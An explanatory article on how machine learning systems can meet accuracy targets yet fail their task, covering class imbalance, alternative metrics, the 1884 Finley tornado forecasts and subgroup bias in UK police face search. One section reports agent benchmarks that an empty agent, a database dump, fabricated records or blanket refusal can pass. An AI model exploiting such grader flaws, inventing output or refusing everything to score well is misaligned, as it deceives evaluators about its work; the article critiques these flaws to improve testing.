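# Misleading performance requirements in machine learning: how a system can meet its accuracy target and fail its task

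## What a performance requirement says and what it leaves open

A performance requirement is a condition that a system's measured performance must meet before someone accepts, buys or keeps using the system. Machine learning systems learn from example data, and nobody expects them to be right every time, so the customer has to decide how often they must be right. Many customers set a single figure, such as "at least 99% accurate". Such a requirement is misleading when a system can meet it and still fail at its task.

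Suppose a hospital wants software to screen 10,000 patients for an illness that 100 of them have. One supplier offers a tool that labels every patient healthy. It is wrong only about the 100 ill patients, so it is 99% accurate. A second supplier's tool finds 80 of the ill patients and wrongly flags 198 healthy ones. Its 20 misses and 198 false alarms add up to 218 errors, so it is 97.8% accurate. If the contract requires 99% accuracy, the hospital has to reject the second tool and accept the first, even though the first finds none of the ill patients.

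"Always answer healthy" is a trivial baseline, a rule that uses no information about the case and whose score any useful system should beat. It scores best here because healthy patients far outnumber ill ones.

### The counts behind the figures

For the working tool, the one that finds 80 of the ill, the 10,000 patients fall into four groups:

| | Tool raises an alarm | Tool answers "healthy" | Total |
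|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is ill | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| Patient is healthy | 198 false positives (FP) | 9,702 true negatives (TN) | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The usual metrics are all ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Working tool | Always "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the tool gets right | (TP + TN) / all cases | 97.8% | 99% |
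| Recall | Share of ill patients that the tool finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 0% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy patients that the tool leaves alone | TN / (TN + FP) | 98% | 100% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 28.8% | undefined (no alarms) |
| Prevalence | Share of ill patients in the population | (TP + FN) / all cases | 1% | 1% |

Doctors often say sensitivity for recall and positive predictive value for precision. Prevalence is the medical term for what statisticians often call the base rate. It is the same in both columns because it describes the patients, not the tool.

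A precision of 28.8% means that about seven alarms in ten are false. Whether the hospital can accept that depends on what follows an alarm, since an unnecessary blood test is usually much less harmful than an unnecessary operation. This question is easy to miss when looking only at accuracy, because accuracy counts a missed illness and a false alarm as one error each.

Most tools of this sort compute a score for each patient and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a decision threshold, which somebody has to set. A lower threshold finds more of the ill but also flags more of the healthy. Every figure in the working tool's column except prevalence therefore depends on the threshold. At a higher threshold, the tool might find only 50 of the ill and wrongly flag 40 healthy patients. It would then make 90 errors and reach an accuracy of 99.1%. The supplier would meet the contract by raising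 the threshold, without changing the underlying model, and the tool would miss 30 more ill patients.

### What "at least 99% accurate" leaves open

A performance requirement that two parties could test and agree on would have to specify the metric, its minimum value, the population of cases, the decision threshold, what counts as a case and as a correct answer, and how to calculate any averages. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, instead identify four choices: selecting metrics, balancing them against each other, measuring them on suitable data, and setting the level of acceptance. They argue that all four involve value judgements as well as technical ones, because each affects which errors people will have to bear.

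A requirement that names accuracy can still leave the metric open, because the word has a standard definition in machine learning but none in everyday speech, and suppliers write for everyday readers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues open with a skin cancer app advertised with "99.8% accuracy", and observe that an app that never reported melanoma could score about as high across the general population. But the Associated Press headline they cite says 99.8% accuracy "in ruling out cancer", which might mean the share of all-clears that are right, a different quantity. For the hospital's working tool, this share is 9,702 out of 9,722, also 99.8%. Its supplier could truthfully advertise that figure even though the tool misses one ill patient in five and fails a 99% accuracy test.

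The requirement also sets a minimum value. An accuracy of 99% permits 100 errors over 10,000 patients, so a tool could miss all 100 ill patients and still pass if it raised no false alarms. A tool that found 80 of them could raise at most 80 false alarms, which requires a specificity of about 99.2%. Asking what the hospital needs would not lead to the 99% figure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues treat the minimum as a decision about how much harm is tolerable, and it depends on the tool's job. They think a melanoma detector that replaces dermatologists' yearly checks of high-risk patients would have to outperform the dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might not need to perform as well. If the minimum is "as good as a human", someone must still choose between the average clinician and the best one.

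The same tool also scores differently in different settings. Suppose it is used in a specialist clinic where 1,000 of 10,000 patients are ill, and its recall and specificity stay the same. It now finds 800 ill patients and raises 180 false alarms. Its precision rises from 28.8% to 81.6% and its accuracy falls to 96.2%, while the accuracy of the always-healthy rule drops to 90%. A 95% accuracy requirement would therefore accept the tool and reject the always-healthy rule in the clinic, but it would accept both in the general screening programme.

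A case could be a patient, a visit or an image, and the choice matters when some patients contribute several images. Whether an answer is correct depends on the reference it is compared with, which could be a biopsy, a specialist's opinion or the diagnosis a year later. The contract also doesn't specify how to count patients for whom the tool returns no answer. A supplier who leaves them out reports accuracy only on the remaining patients, and the share who remain, called the tool's coverage, may be well below 100%.

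The choice of averaging method can by itself change which system scores higher. With all patients pooled, the working tool scores 97.8% and the always-healthy rule scores 99%. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy among the ill and the accuracy among the healthy, is 89% for the tool and 50% for the rule. A hospital group would face a similar choice between pooling the patients of all its sites and averaging the sites' scores.

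The requirement "at least 99% accurate" sets a minimum value and, if "accurate" is read in its technical sense, a metric. Whoever runs the acceptance test chooses everything else about the test, possibly after seeing the results.

### An audit check for misleading requirements

One attempt to have these choices inspected is a catalogue of about 200 requirements for auditing machine learning applications, which the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA and the machine learning institute of Johannes Kepler University Linz presented in March 2021. In *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) show how auditors would use it in five scenarios where projects go wrong, the first headed "Misleading Performance Requirements". Their example has the same numbers as the hospital's. Of 10,000 patients, 100 test positive for an illness, so a model that always predicts "healthy" is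 99% accurate and completely useless. They suggest recall or the miss rate (the share of ill patients that the model overlooks) as a better measure. Recall alone is not enough, however, since a tool that flags all 10,000 patients scores 100%.

As a safeguard, the catalogue requires an auditor with knowledge of machine learning, the application area or both to judge whether the minimum performance requirements are meaningful and reasonable for the task. Several other entries support this check. The developer must define minimum values as the measure of success, and the metric must fit both the task and the training objective. The model must then reach the minimum on representative test data not used in its development.

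Another entry requires proof that methods other than machine learning cannot solve the task well enough to meet the stated requirements. Applied literally, this entry would expose the problem with the hospital's contract, although Winter and colleagues do not make the connection. The contract requires 99% accuracy, which a one-line rule can achieve. An auditor would therefore have to ask whether the requirement is wrong or the hospital does not need machine learning.

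Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly auditors apply "meaningful and reasonable", because TÜV AUSTRIA keeps its notes for auditors confidential. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), a review of several certification schemes, objects that auditors elsewhere cannot certify anything with a catalogue that is not public.

The 2021 catalogue also covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, and only the lower two of four criticality levels. Level 2 includes systems that could cause limited, non-permanent harm to living beings. Level 3 begins where they could die or suffer lifelong restrictions. A detector for a serious illness would belong in Level 3, so the catalogue could not have been used to certify the kind of system that Winter and colleagues used as their example.

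TÜV AUSTRIA and its partners have since tightened the check. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, insist that both the metrics and their minimum values come from a risk analysis of the specific use. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, include this in the successor catalogue, along with a precise definition of the application domain and a statistical test on independent samples from it. An auditor can then judge a 99% target against a written account of the harm from missing a patient, rather than against a general sense of what is reasonable.

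### How teams arrive at their targets

In *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) asked four data scientists, two in research and two in industry, how performance requirements are set. One with over 20 years of experience insisted that a project cannot succeed unless the client and the developer specify the evaluation metric, but added that customers "don't understand the performance measures." Another brought up the trivial baseline unprompted, pointing out that if 10% of the records in a dataset contain errors, a classifier that never reports an error is 90% accurate.

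The veteran said that most people misread precision because they do not realise it depends on prevalence. His remedy was lift, the factor by which a model improves on random choice. He gave the example of a model that picks out women between 20 and 40, who make up 15% of a population. At 60% precision, the model has a lift of 4, which he considered good. The hospital's working tool has a precision of only 28.8%, which looks poor, but at a prevalence of 1% its lift is nearly 29. The four interviews show that experienced practitioners knew the problem well and had met it in clients, but they cannot show how common such misreadings are.

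*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 50 interview and survey studies with more than 4,758 participants. In 17 of the 50, practitioners complained of unrealistic expectations among customers, managers or colleagues. Some customers demanded very high accuracy that was impossible with the available data and money. Some demanded no false positives, a condition that the always-healthy rule satisfies. Vague problem statements, which made it hard to translate business goals into metrics, also came up in 17 studies. In 19, practitioners found models hard to test without a specification, and one difficulty was deciding where to set the accuracy threshold. These counts don't measure the share of projects that have each problem, and Nahar and colleagues caution that a study may omit a problem because its researchers didn't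 ask about it.

Part of the explanation may be who writes the requirements. In the Brazilian answers to an international survey, Villamizar and Lopes (2024), in *Industrial Practices of Requirements Engineering for ML-Enabled Systems in Brazil*, found that data scientists do most of the requirements work, and that respondents reported low customer engagement and a poor grasp of the business problem. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) adds that organisations often do not share the requirements of the wider system with the model's developers, whose testing then rarely goes beyond properties such as accuracy. A developer in that position will tend to choose the figure that is easiest to compute. One respondent in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) took accuracy above 80% as proof that a model is fair, which accuracy alone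 cannot show.

Most of this evidence concerns models that a team trains for one task. Many teams now build on large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots, which they rent from another company. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who develop such products, between February and May 2025. The appetite for a single figure had survived the change of technology. One data scientist reported the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, because it was "the easiest way to have one number", and accepted that the audience might not know what it meant. (The hospital's working tool has an F1 of 42%, a figure from which nobody could work out that it finds 80% of the ill.)

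The minimum value had weakened. Participants described not knowing whether a score of 40% was good or bad. Formal tests were also scarce, at least for agents, which are systems in which a language model carries out multi-step tasks using other software. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 teams in depth and found that 75% of them evaluated their agents without a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with expected outputs. In the accompanying survey of deployed systems, only 39% of respondents compared the agent with existing software or human work, and 74% relied on people to check its output. Human checking may well catch failures that a score would miss, but a team that doesn't compare its agent with the alternatives can't tell whether a simpler one would do as well.

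In 2019 the complaint was that customers fixed on numbers they did not understand. By 2025 some teams were collecting numbers without attaching any condition to them, though the samples are too different to prove a trend. One of van der Maden and colleagues' participants worked on case management software, where her colleagues had agreed to measure "groundedness", the extent to which the product's answers are based on the customer's own documents. They chose it because they objected to it less than to the other options. When she asked what they would do about a score of 0.5, and whether a bad enough result would make them withdraw the product, nobody answered.

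## Rare events: when doing nothing passes the test

Accuracy is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by how common each class is. Of all the hospital's patients, the share who are ill and whom the tool finds is prevalence × recall. The share who are healthy and whom it leaves alone is (1 − prevalence) × specificity. Together they make up the tool's correct answers:

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

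The working tool's accuracy is 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.98, or 97.8%. Recall has a weight of only 1%, so a tool that went from finding none of the ill to finding all of them would gain one percentage point of accuracy. A drop of about one percentage point in specificity would cancel that gain.

A rule that always answers "healthy" has a recall of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its accuracy is 1 − prevalence. A rule that always answers "ill" has an accuracy equal to the prevalence. The best trivial baseline therefore has the larger of these two accuracies. Guessing at random doesn't help, because its expected accuracy lies between them.

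A tool is more accurate than the always-healthy rule only if more than half of its alarms are right, because each true alarm adds one correct answer relative to that rule and each false alarm subtracts one. The working tool raises 80 true alarms and 198 false ones, so it gets 118 fewer answers right than the rule.

### The Finley affair

Meteorologists had this argument in 1884. In the spring of that year John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether tornadoes would occur in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually for eight hours at a time. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

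| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported that 96.6% of his forecasts had come true overall. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that anyone could have scored 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions. He accused Finley of a "serious fallacy" in treating forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult.

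Gilbert left out the 2,680 easy successes. He divided the hits by all the occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, which gives 28 / (28 + 72 + 23), or about 23%. Never forecasting a tornado scores zero on this measure. Gilbert was still not satisfied, because the ratio also depends on how common the event is (for Finley's "no tornado" forecasts it is 96.6%). He therefore subtracted the hits expected by chance. Someone who made 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions could expect about 1.8 hits, and subtracting 1.8 from both the top and the bottom of the fraction gives 21.6%.

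The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted Finley's false positive rate from his recall, 54.9% − 2.6%, and got 52.3%. On this measure, any rule that ignores the weather has an expected score of zero, whether it always warns, never warns or tosses a coin. In 1888 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle corrected accuracy itself for chance. A random forecaster who issued as many tornado warnings as Finley would be right about 94.7% of the time, and Finley's accuracy was 36% of the way from that figure to 100%. Finley was still less accurate than a forecaster who never warns. The random forecaster is easier to beat because nearly all of its 100 warnings would be false alarms. Doolittle did not think his own figure had any scientific value. Later meteorologists reinvented several of these measures under new names, and Doolittle's is now called the Heidke skill score.

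Finley's forecasts carried a good deal of information that their accuracy did not show. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of the others. The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen used this comparison to test any forecast, on the principle that different predictions should precede different weather. He tried it on temperature forecasts for Hamburg in the summer of 1883. Warm weather followed 17% of the month-ahead forecasts of "warm" and 14% of those of "cold", so those forecasts were close to worthless. The figures for the daily forecasts were 77% and 0%. Köppen thought no single number could fairly express the worth of a forecast.

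Even a well-chosen number is easy to misread. The odds of a tornado were 28 to 72 after Finley forecast one and 23 to 2,680 after he did not. The odds ratio is about 45, meaning the odds were about 45 times as high after a tornado forecast. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, wrongly describes this as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit, when those odds were 28 to 72.

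Hazen defended Finley in *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887). He complained that Gilbert's ratio counted a tornado just across the border from the predicted district twice against the forecaster, as a false alarm and as a miss. He also wanted some credit for correct forecasts of "no tornado" in districts next to a threatened one. For Finley's forecasts of June 1885, Gilbert's ratio gave 15%, while Hazen's own scheme, which weighted each tornado by its distance from the predicted district, gave 49%. His argument about correct negatives has merit, because ruling out a tornado next door to a storm is harder than ruling one out on a calm day, and Gilbert's ratio ignores both.

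According to *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, a history from the US National Weather Service, General William B. Hazen stopped the tornado forecasts in 1887 because he believed they would do more harm than the tornadoes.

### Agents that do nothing

Some benchmarks for AI agents have also rewarded doing nothing. In τ-bench, which the software company Sierra launched in 2024, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and has to follow the company's rules. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the company's database unchanged.

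Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that impossible requests made up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that returned only empty responses passed all of them, and its 38% score on the airline tasks beat the 35% scored by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Impossible requests are not rare here. The empty agent passes because the test checks the end state, which is the same after a reasoned refusal as after no work at all.

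Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks by printing the entire database, because the grader only searched the agent's reply for a piece of text from the database. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the language model used as a judge accepted an empty reply where the right answer was "N/A". Seven of the ten benchmarks in the audit had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant ability or fail despite having it.

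Repairs to τ-bench have dealt mainly with other faults. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page counts 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as faulty, for reasons such as wrong answer keys, and Princeton HAL now offers a version with the other 26. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement reports corrected tasks and tighter grading after audits by Amazon and others. But *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) documents that the March 2026 release still grades airline tasks on the final database and any required outputs. An agent that does nothing would therefore still pass any airline task that requires an unchanged database and no particular output.

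*SentinelBench* (2026) addresses the problem more directly. Its agents watch a simulated application for an event, and in 20 of the tasks the event never occurs. An agent passes those tasks only if it is still watching or working when the simulation ends, so an agent that gives up at the start fails them. An agent that watches forever passes them but fails the tasks that require it to act.

When agents have to deliver data, a grader can compare it with the correct data, but not all graders do. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own ComtradeBench, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. An empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1, and invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones, because the grader checked the format and the agent's own report. The surrounding software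 also handled most of the task, including retrying requests and removing duplicates, so a script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, against 97.5 for two leading models. Changing only the grader left all the models tied. When Zhang and colleagues also made the models do the work the software had been doing, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974.

Refusing every request is another way of doing nothing. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that 60% of the core safety benchmarks it examines measure only unsafe behaviour, so a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe on them.

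### Every replacement has its own empty solution

Replacing accuracy with another single measure just lets a different useless system pass. A tool that flags everyone has perfect recall. A tool that flags only the patient it scores highest has perfect precision if that flag is correct, but it misses the other 99 cases.

Three common measures try to combine both concerns:

- Balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2
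- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall
- Matthews correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here is how they judge the working tool, the same tool at a stricter threshold, and three empty rules:

| | Working tool | Stricter threshold | One sure alarm | Flag everyone | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 80 | 50 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
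| False alarms | 198 | 40 | 0 | 9,900 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 97.8% | 99.1% | 99.01% | 1% | 99% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| Precision | 28.8% | 55.6% | 100% | 1% | undefined |
| Balanced accuracy | 89% | 74.8% | 50.5% | 50% | 50% |
| F1 | 42.3% | 52.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.10 | undefined | undefined |

All three measures give the empty rules low scores. But F1 and the Matthews correlation are higher at the stricter threshold, while balanced accuracy is higher at the working tool's threshold, because the measures weigh the two kinds of error differently.

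Balanced accuracy is Peirce's measure on a different scale, running from 50% for an uninformative rule to 100%. It gives the 100 ill patients as much weight as the 9,900 healthy ones, so one missed patient lowers the score as much as 99 false alarms. The score can therefore be high even when false alarms far outnumber the patients found. A tool with 90% recall and 90% specificity would score 90%, slightly above the working tool, while raising 990 false alarms to find 90 patients.

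F1 leaves out the true negatives, as Gilbert's ratio did, and the two always rank systems in the same order. This works well when positives are rare, but when they are common, a system can get a high F1 by flagging everything. The rule "always positive" has an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the prevalence. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect on R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell the classes apart to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records, more than any other model, but scored only 0.702. On balanced accuracy, always answering "unsafe" scores 0.5.

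The Matthews correlation uses all four counts. Its square is a score that Doolittle proposed in 1885, and Finley's forecasts score 0.142, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38. Swapping the number of misses with the number of false alarms does not change the correlation, so it cannot be used to tell which kind of error a tool mostly makes. A hospital would usually care more about that than about the correlation.

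### The same tool on a rarer illness

Precision, F1 and the Matthews correlation also change with prevalence, even if the tool itself does not. Precision can be written as

precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)]

Suppose the hospital extends its screening to a population in which only 10 of 10,000 people are ill. With the same recall and specificity, the tool finds 8 of them and raises about 200 false alarms. Its precision falls from 28.8% to 3.8%, so only about one alarm in 26 is right. The table adds the specialist clinic for comparison:

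| Prevalence | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Precision | 81.6% | 28.8% | 3.8% |
| F1 | 80.8% | 42.3% | 7.3% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

When prevalence falls from 1% to 0.1%, accuracy rises slightly but nearly all the alarms become false. The odds that an alarm is right equal the odds of illness beforehand multiplied by recall / (1 − specificity). For this tool, that ratio is 0.80 / 0.02 = 40, so an alarm raises the odds of illness from 1:99 to 40:99 at a prevalence of 1%, and from 1:999 to 40:999 at 0.1%. To keep its precision at the lower prevalence, the tool would have to cut its false positive rate from 2% to 0.2%.

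The multiplier also explains Finley's result. His tornado forecasts raised the odds of a tornado about 21-fold, but tornadoes were so rare that he needed a 54-fold increase before most of his warnings would come true and he would be more accurate than someone who never forecast a tornado.

### Areas under curves

All the measures so far depend on the decision threshold. Two others summarise performance across all thresholds. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random scores give an expected area of 0.5. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Random scores give an area about equal to the prevalence, which is 1% at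 the hospital.

Neither shows how the tool performs at the threshold the hospital will use. The ROC area can also make the number of false alarms look small. Even a high area of 0.95 means that, on average, 5% of healthy people score higher than an ill patient. In the hospital's population that is 495 people, nearly five times the number of ill patients.

For this reason many researchers recommend the precision-recall area when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute this advice in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They start from the fact that the ROC area equals one minus the average false positive rate, taken with the threshold set at each ill patient's score in turn. The precision-recall area is calculated the same way, except that each false positive rate is first divided by the share of all patients whom the tool flags at that threshold,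 and the average is multiplied by the share of healthy patients before it is subtracted from one. The tool flags few patients at high thresholds, so the division gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking.

McDermott and colleagues then consider a mistake in which a healthy patient ranks just above an ill one. Swapping the two raises the ROC area by the same amount wherever the pair ranks, but it raises the precision-recall area more when their scores are high. The choice between the areas should therefore depend on how the hospital will use the scores, rather than on rarity alone. If it has 50 appointments to give to the highest-scoring patients, mistakes near the top matter most. The low-scoring ill patients matter most when the hospital must not miss anyone, and the precision-recall area gives them the least weight.

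They also prove that when the illness is rare enough in one group of patients compared with another, and the first group's scores are well calibrated, the correction that most improves the precision-recall area lies entirely within the second group. In a simulation with prevalences of 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing whichever of a few random reorderings gave the largest area made the ranking within the 1% group worse. Tests on four real datasets supported the prediction where the groups' prevalences differed more, but gave mixed results where they were similar.

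There is still a narrower case for using the precision-recall area. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that it favours models that do well at low false positive rates, which is why people recommend it for skewed data, but adds that small samples with few positives give imprecise estimates of the curve. If one model's curve lies above another's throughout, the precision-recall and ROC areas rank the two models the same way, so the choice between the areas matters only when the curves cross.

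### When plain accuracy is a fair choice

Accuracy counts all errors equally, so it is the right measure when every error does about the same harm, even if the event is rare. If a missed illness did no more harm than a false alarm, the hospital would do better to buy nothing than to buy the working tool. Errors are closer to equally harmful when sorting letters by handwritten postcode, since misreading a 1 as a 7 or a 7 as a 1 sends a letter to the wrong place.

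Accuracy is easier to interpret when the classes are about equally common. If a system has to read digits and all ten are equally frequent, giving the same answer every time is right 10% of the time, so it can only score 99% by reading them. When one class dominates, 99% means little unless the report also gives the score for always guessing that class. Murphy recounts that the meteorologist H. H. Clayton asked for this kind of comparison in 1889. Clayton held that forecasts are valuable only to the extent that they beat the score anyone could get by stating well-known facts about the local climate.

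## Averages that hide failure in a subgroup

A 99% accuracy requirement lets a tool miss every ill patient because ill patients are a small group in a large population. Any other small group is exposed in the same way, whether it consists of patients under 40, photographs taken at night or one kind of task. If a subgroup makes up a share w of all cases and the system's overall accuracy is A, then

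A = w × accuracy in the subgroup + (1 − w) × accuracy elsewhere

Accuracy elsewhere cannot exceed 100%, so the subgroup fares worst when it contains all of the system's errors. Its accuracy can then be as low as

1 − (1 − A) / w

or zero where that expression is negative. A system that is 95% accurate gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong. If the subgroup has 1,000 cases, all 500 errors could fall there and leave it at 50%. If it has 500 cases, the system could get every one of them wrong.

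| Overall accuracy | Lowest accuracy in a 20% subgroup | In a 10% subgroup | In a 5% subgroup | In a 1% subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

A contract would have to require 99.9% accuracy overall to guarantee 90% accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of cases. Testing the group itself is usually easier.

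Real systems make some errors everywhere, so few subgroups do as badly as the bound allows. But a system that is 95% accurate overall and 97% accurate on nine tenths of its cases is only 77% accurate on the remaining tenth.

The same bound applies to recall if w is the subgroup's share of the ill. The hospital's working tool finds 80 of 100 ill patients, so it could miss everyone in a group that makes up a fifth of them. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 patients are under 40, that 20 of those are ill, and that the tool never raises an alarm for anyone under 40:

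| | Under 40 | 40 and over | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Ill patients | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Ill patients found | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| False alarms | 0 | 198 | 198 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Recall | 0% | 100% | 80% |

A hospital that broke accuracy down by age would conclude that the tool works slightly better for younger patients, even though it misses all of their illnesses. Breaking a metric down by group helps only if the metric measures the right thing.

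### The UK police's face search

The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million police photographs of people in custody. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, can search the database for similar faces, and forces run about 25,000 such searches a month. The headline result in the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test is that the software returns a match in over 99% of searches for people who are in the database.

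The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the full results. The laboratory tested the software, made by Cognitec, on photographs of 401 volunteers, who were police cadets or came from agencies for actors and extras. It searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 reference photographs, nearly all of them real custody images. The reference set had equal numbers of women and men, and of Asian, Black and White people. It contained another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and did not in the other 3,914.

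With no decision threshold, the top match was the right person in 3,510 of 3,513 searches (99.91%). Three failures leave almost no room for differences between groups. But this figure measures only recall, which would be perfect for a tool that flagged everyone. Without a threshold, the software always returns a candidate, so every search for someone who isn't in the database returns the wrong person.

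A threshold on the similarity score removes weaker matches. In the table below, a false positive is a search for someone outside the reference set that returns a candidate above the threshold.

| Person in the photograph | False positives at 0.7 | False positives at 0.8 | False positives at 0.9 | Recall at 0.8 | Recall at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0% | 99.0% | 91.9% |
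| White | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Black | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the overall false positive rate of 2.7% is far above the rate for White people and below the rates for Asian and Black people. The 5.5% rate for Black people is itself an average across 60 women, at 9.9%, and 51 men, at 0.4%. An auditor who checked ethnicity and gender separately would have found a gap in each, but missed the 9.9% rate for Black women.

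The average also depends on whose pictures the police submit. The laboratory recalculated the same software's results at a threshold of 0.7 for different mixes of people. With equal numbers from each of the six ethnic and gender groups, 34% of searches for people outside the reference set returned a wrong candidate. With the population mix of England and Wales, the figure fell to 15%, and with the mix of people whom police arrest, to 13%. A test on a representative sample would have made the software look much better, because White people, for whom it makes the fewest false matches, would have dominated the sample.

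The people at risk from a false match are those in the database, because police may suspect them. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the submitted picture. In the recalculation for arrests, Black women were about 1% of the people searched for and 9% of the top-ranked wrong candidates. White men were 69% of the people searched for and 29% of the wrong candidates. The laboratory notes that the mix of submitted pictures can affect who appears on the candidate lists more than the software's bias does.

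### The threshold that police chiefs raised and lowered

Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year before the Home Office published these results. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs learned of it in September 2024 from an earlier review by the same laboratory. The National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained about getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

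That share is a poor measure of what the police lost, because it counts wrong candidates as well as right ones and would be 100% with no threshold. The police probably did lose some correct matches. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts recall by about seven percentage points on the laboratory's mostly clear photographs, and probably by more on blurred or badly lit ones. To know whether the higher threshold was too strict, the council would have needed to follow up a sample of the matches that disappeared and count how many were the right person. Wilding and Boffey mention no such count. In a statement carried by DESIblitz, the council's lead for the database defended the reversal as a way to "best protect the public from those who could cause harm".

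The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. On the test photographs, recall is 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and 99.5% at 0.75. If the Home Office's headline figure of "over 99%" comes from those photographs, the police use a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. At such thresholds, at least 9.9% of searches for Black women outside the reference set return a wrong candidate. The Home Office describes this as the software being more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

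Its main defence was that a trained operator compares the faces and an investigating officer then looks for other evidence before acting. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO, the data protection regulator, about the bias despite regular contact.

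The inspectors' findings, reported in November 2026, weaken the defence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead that needs further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

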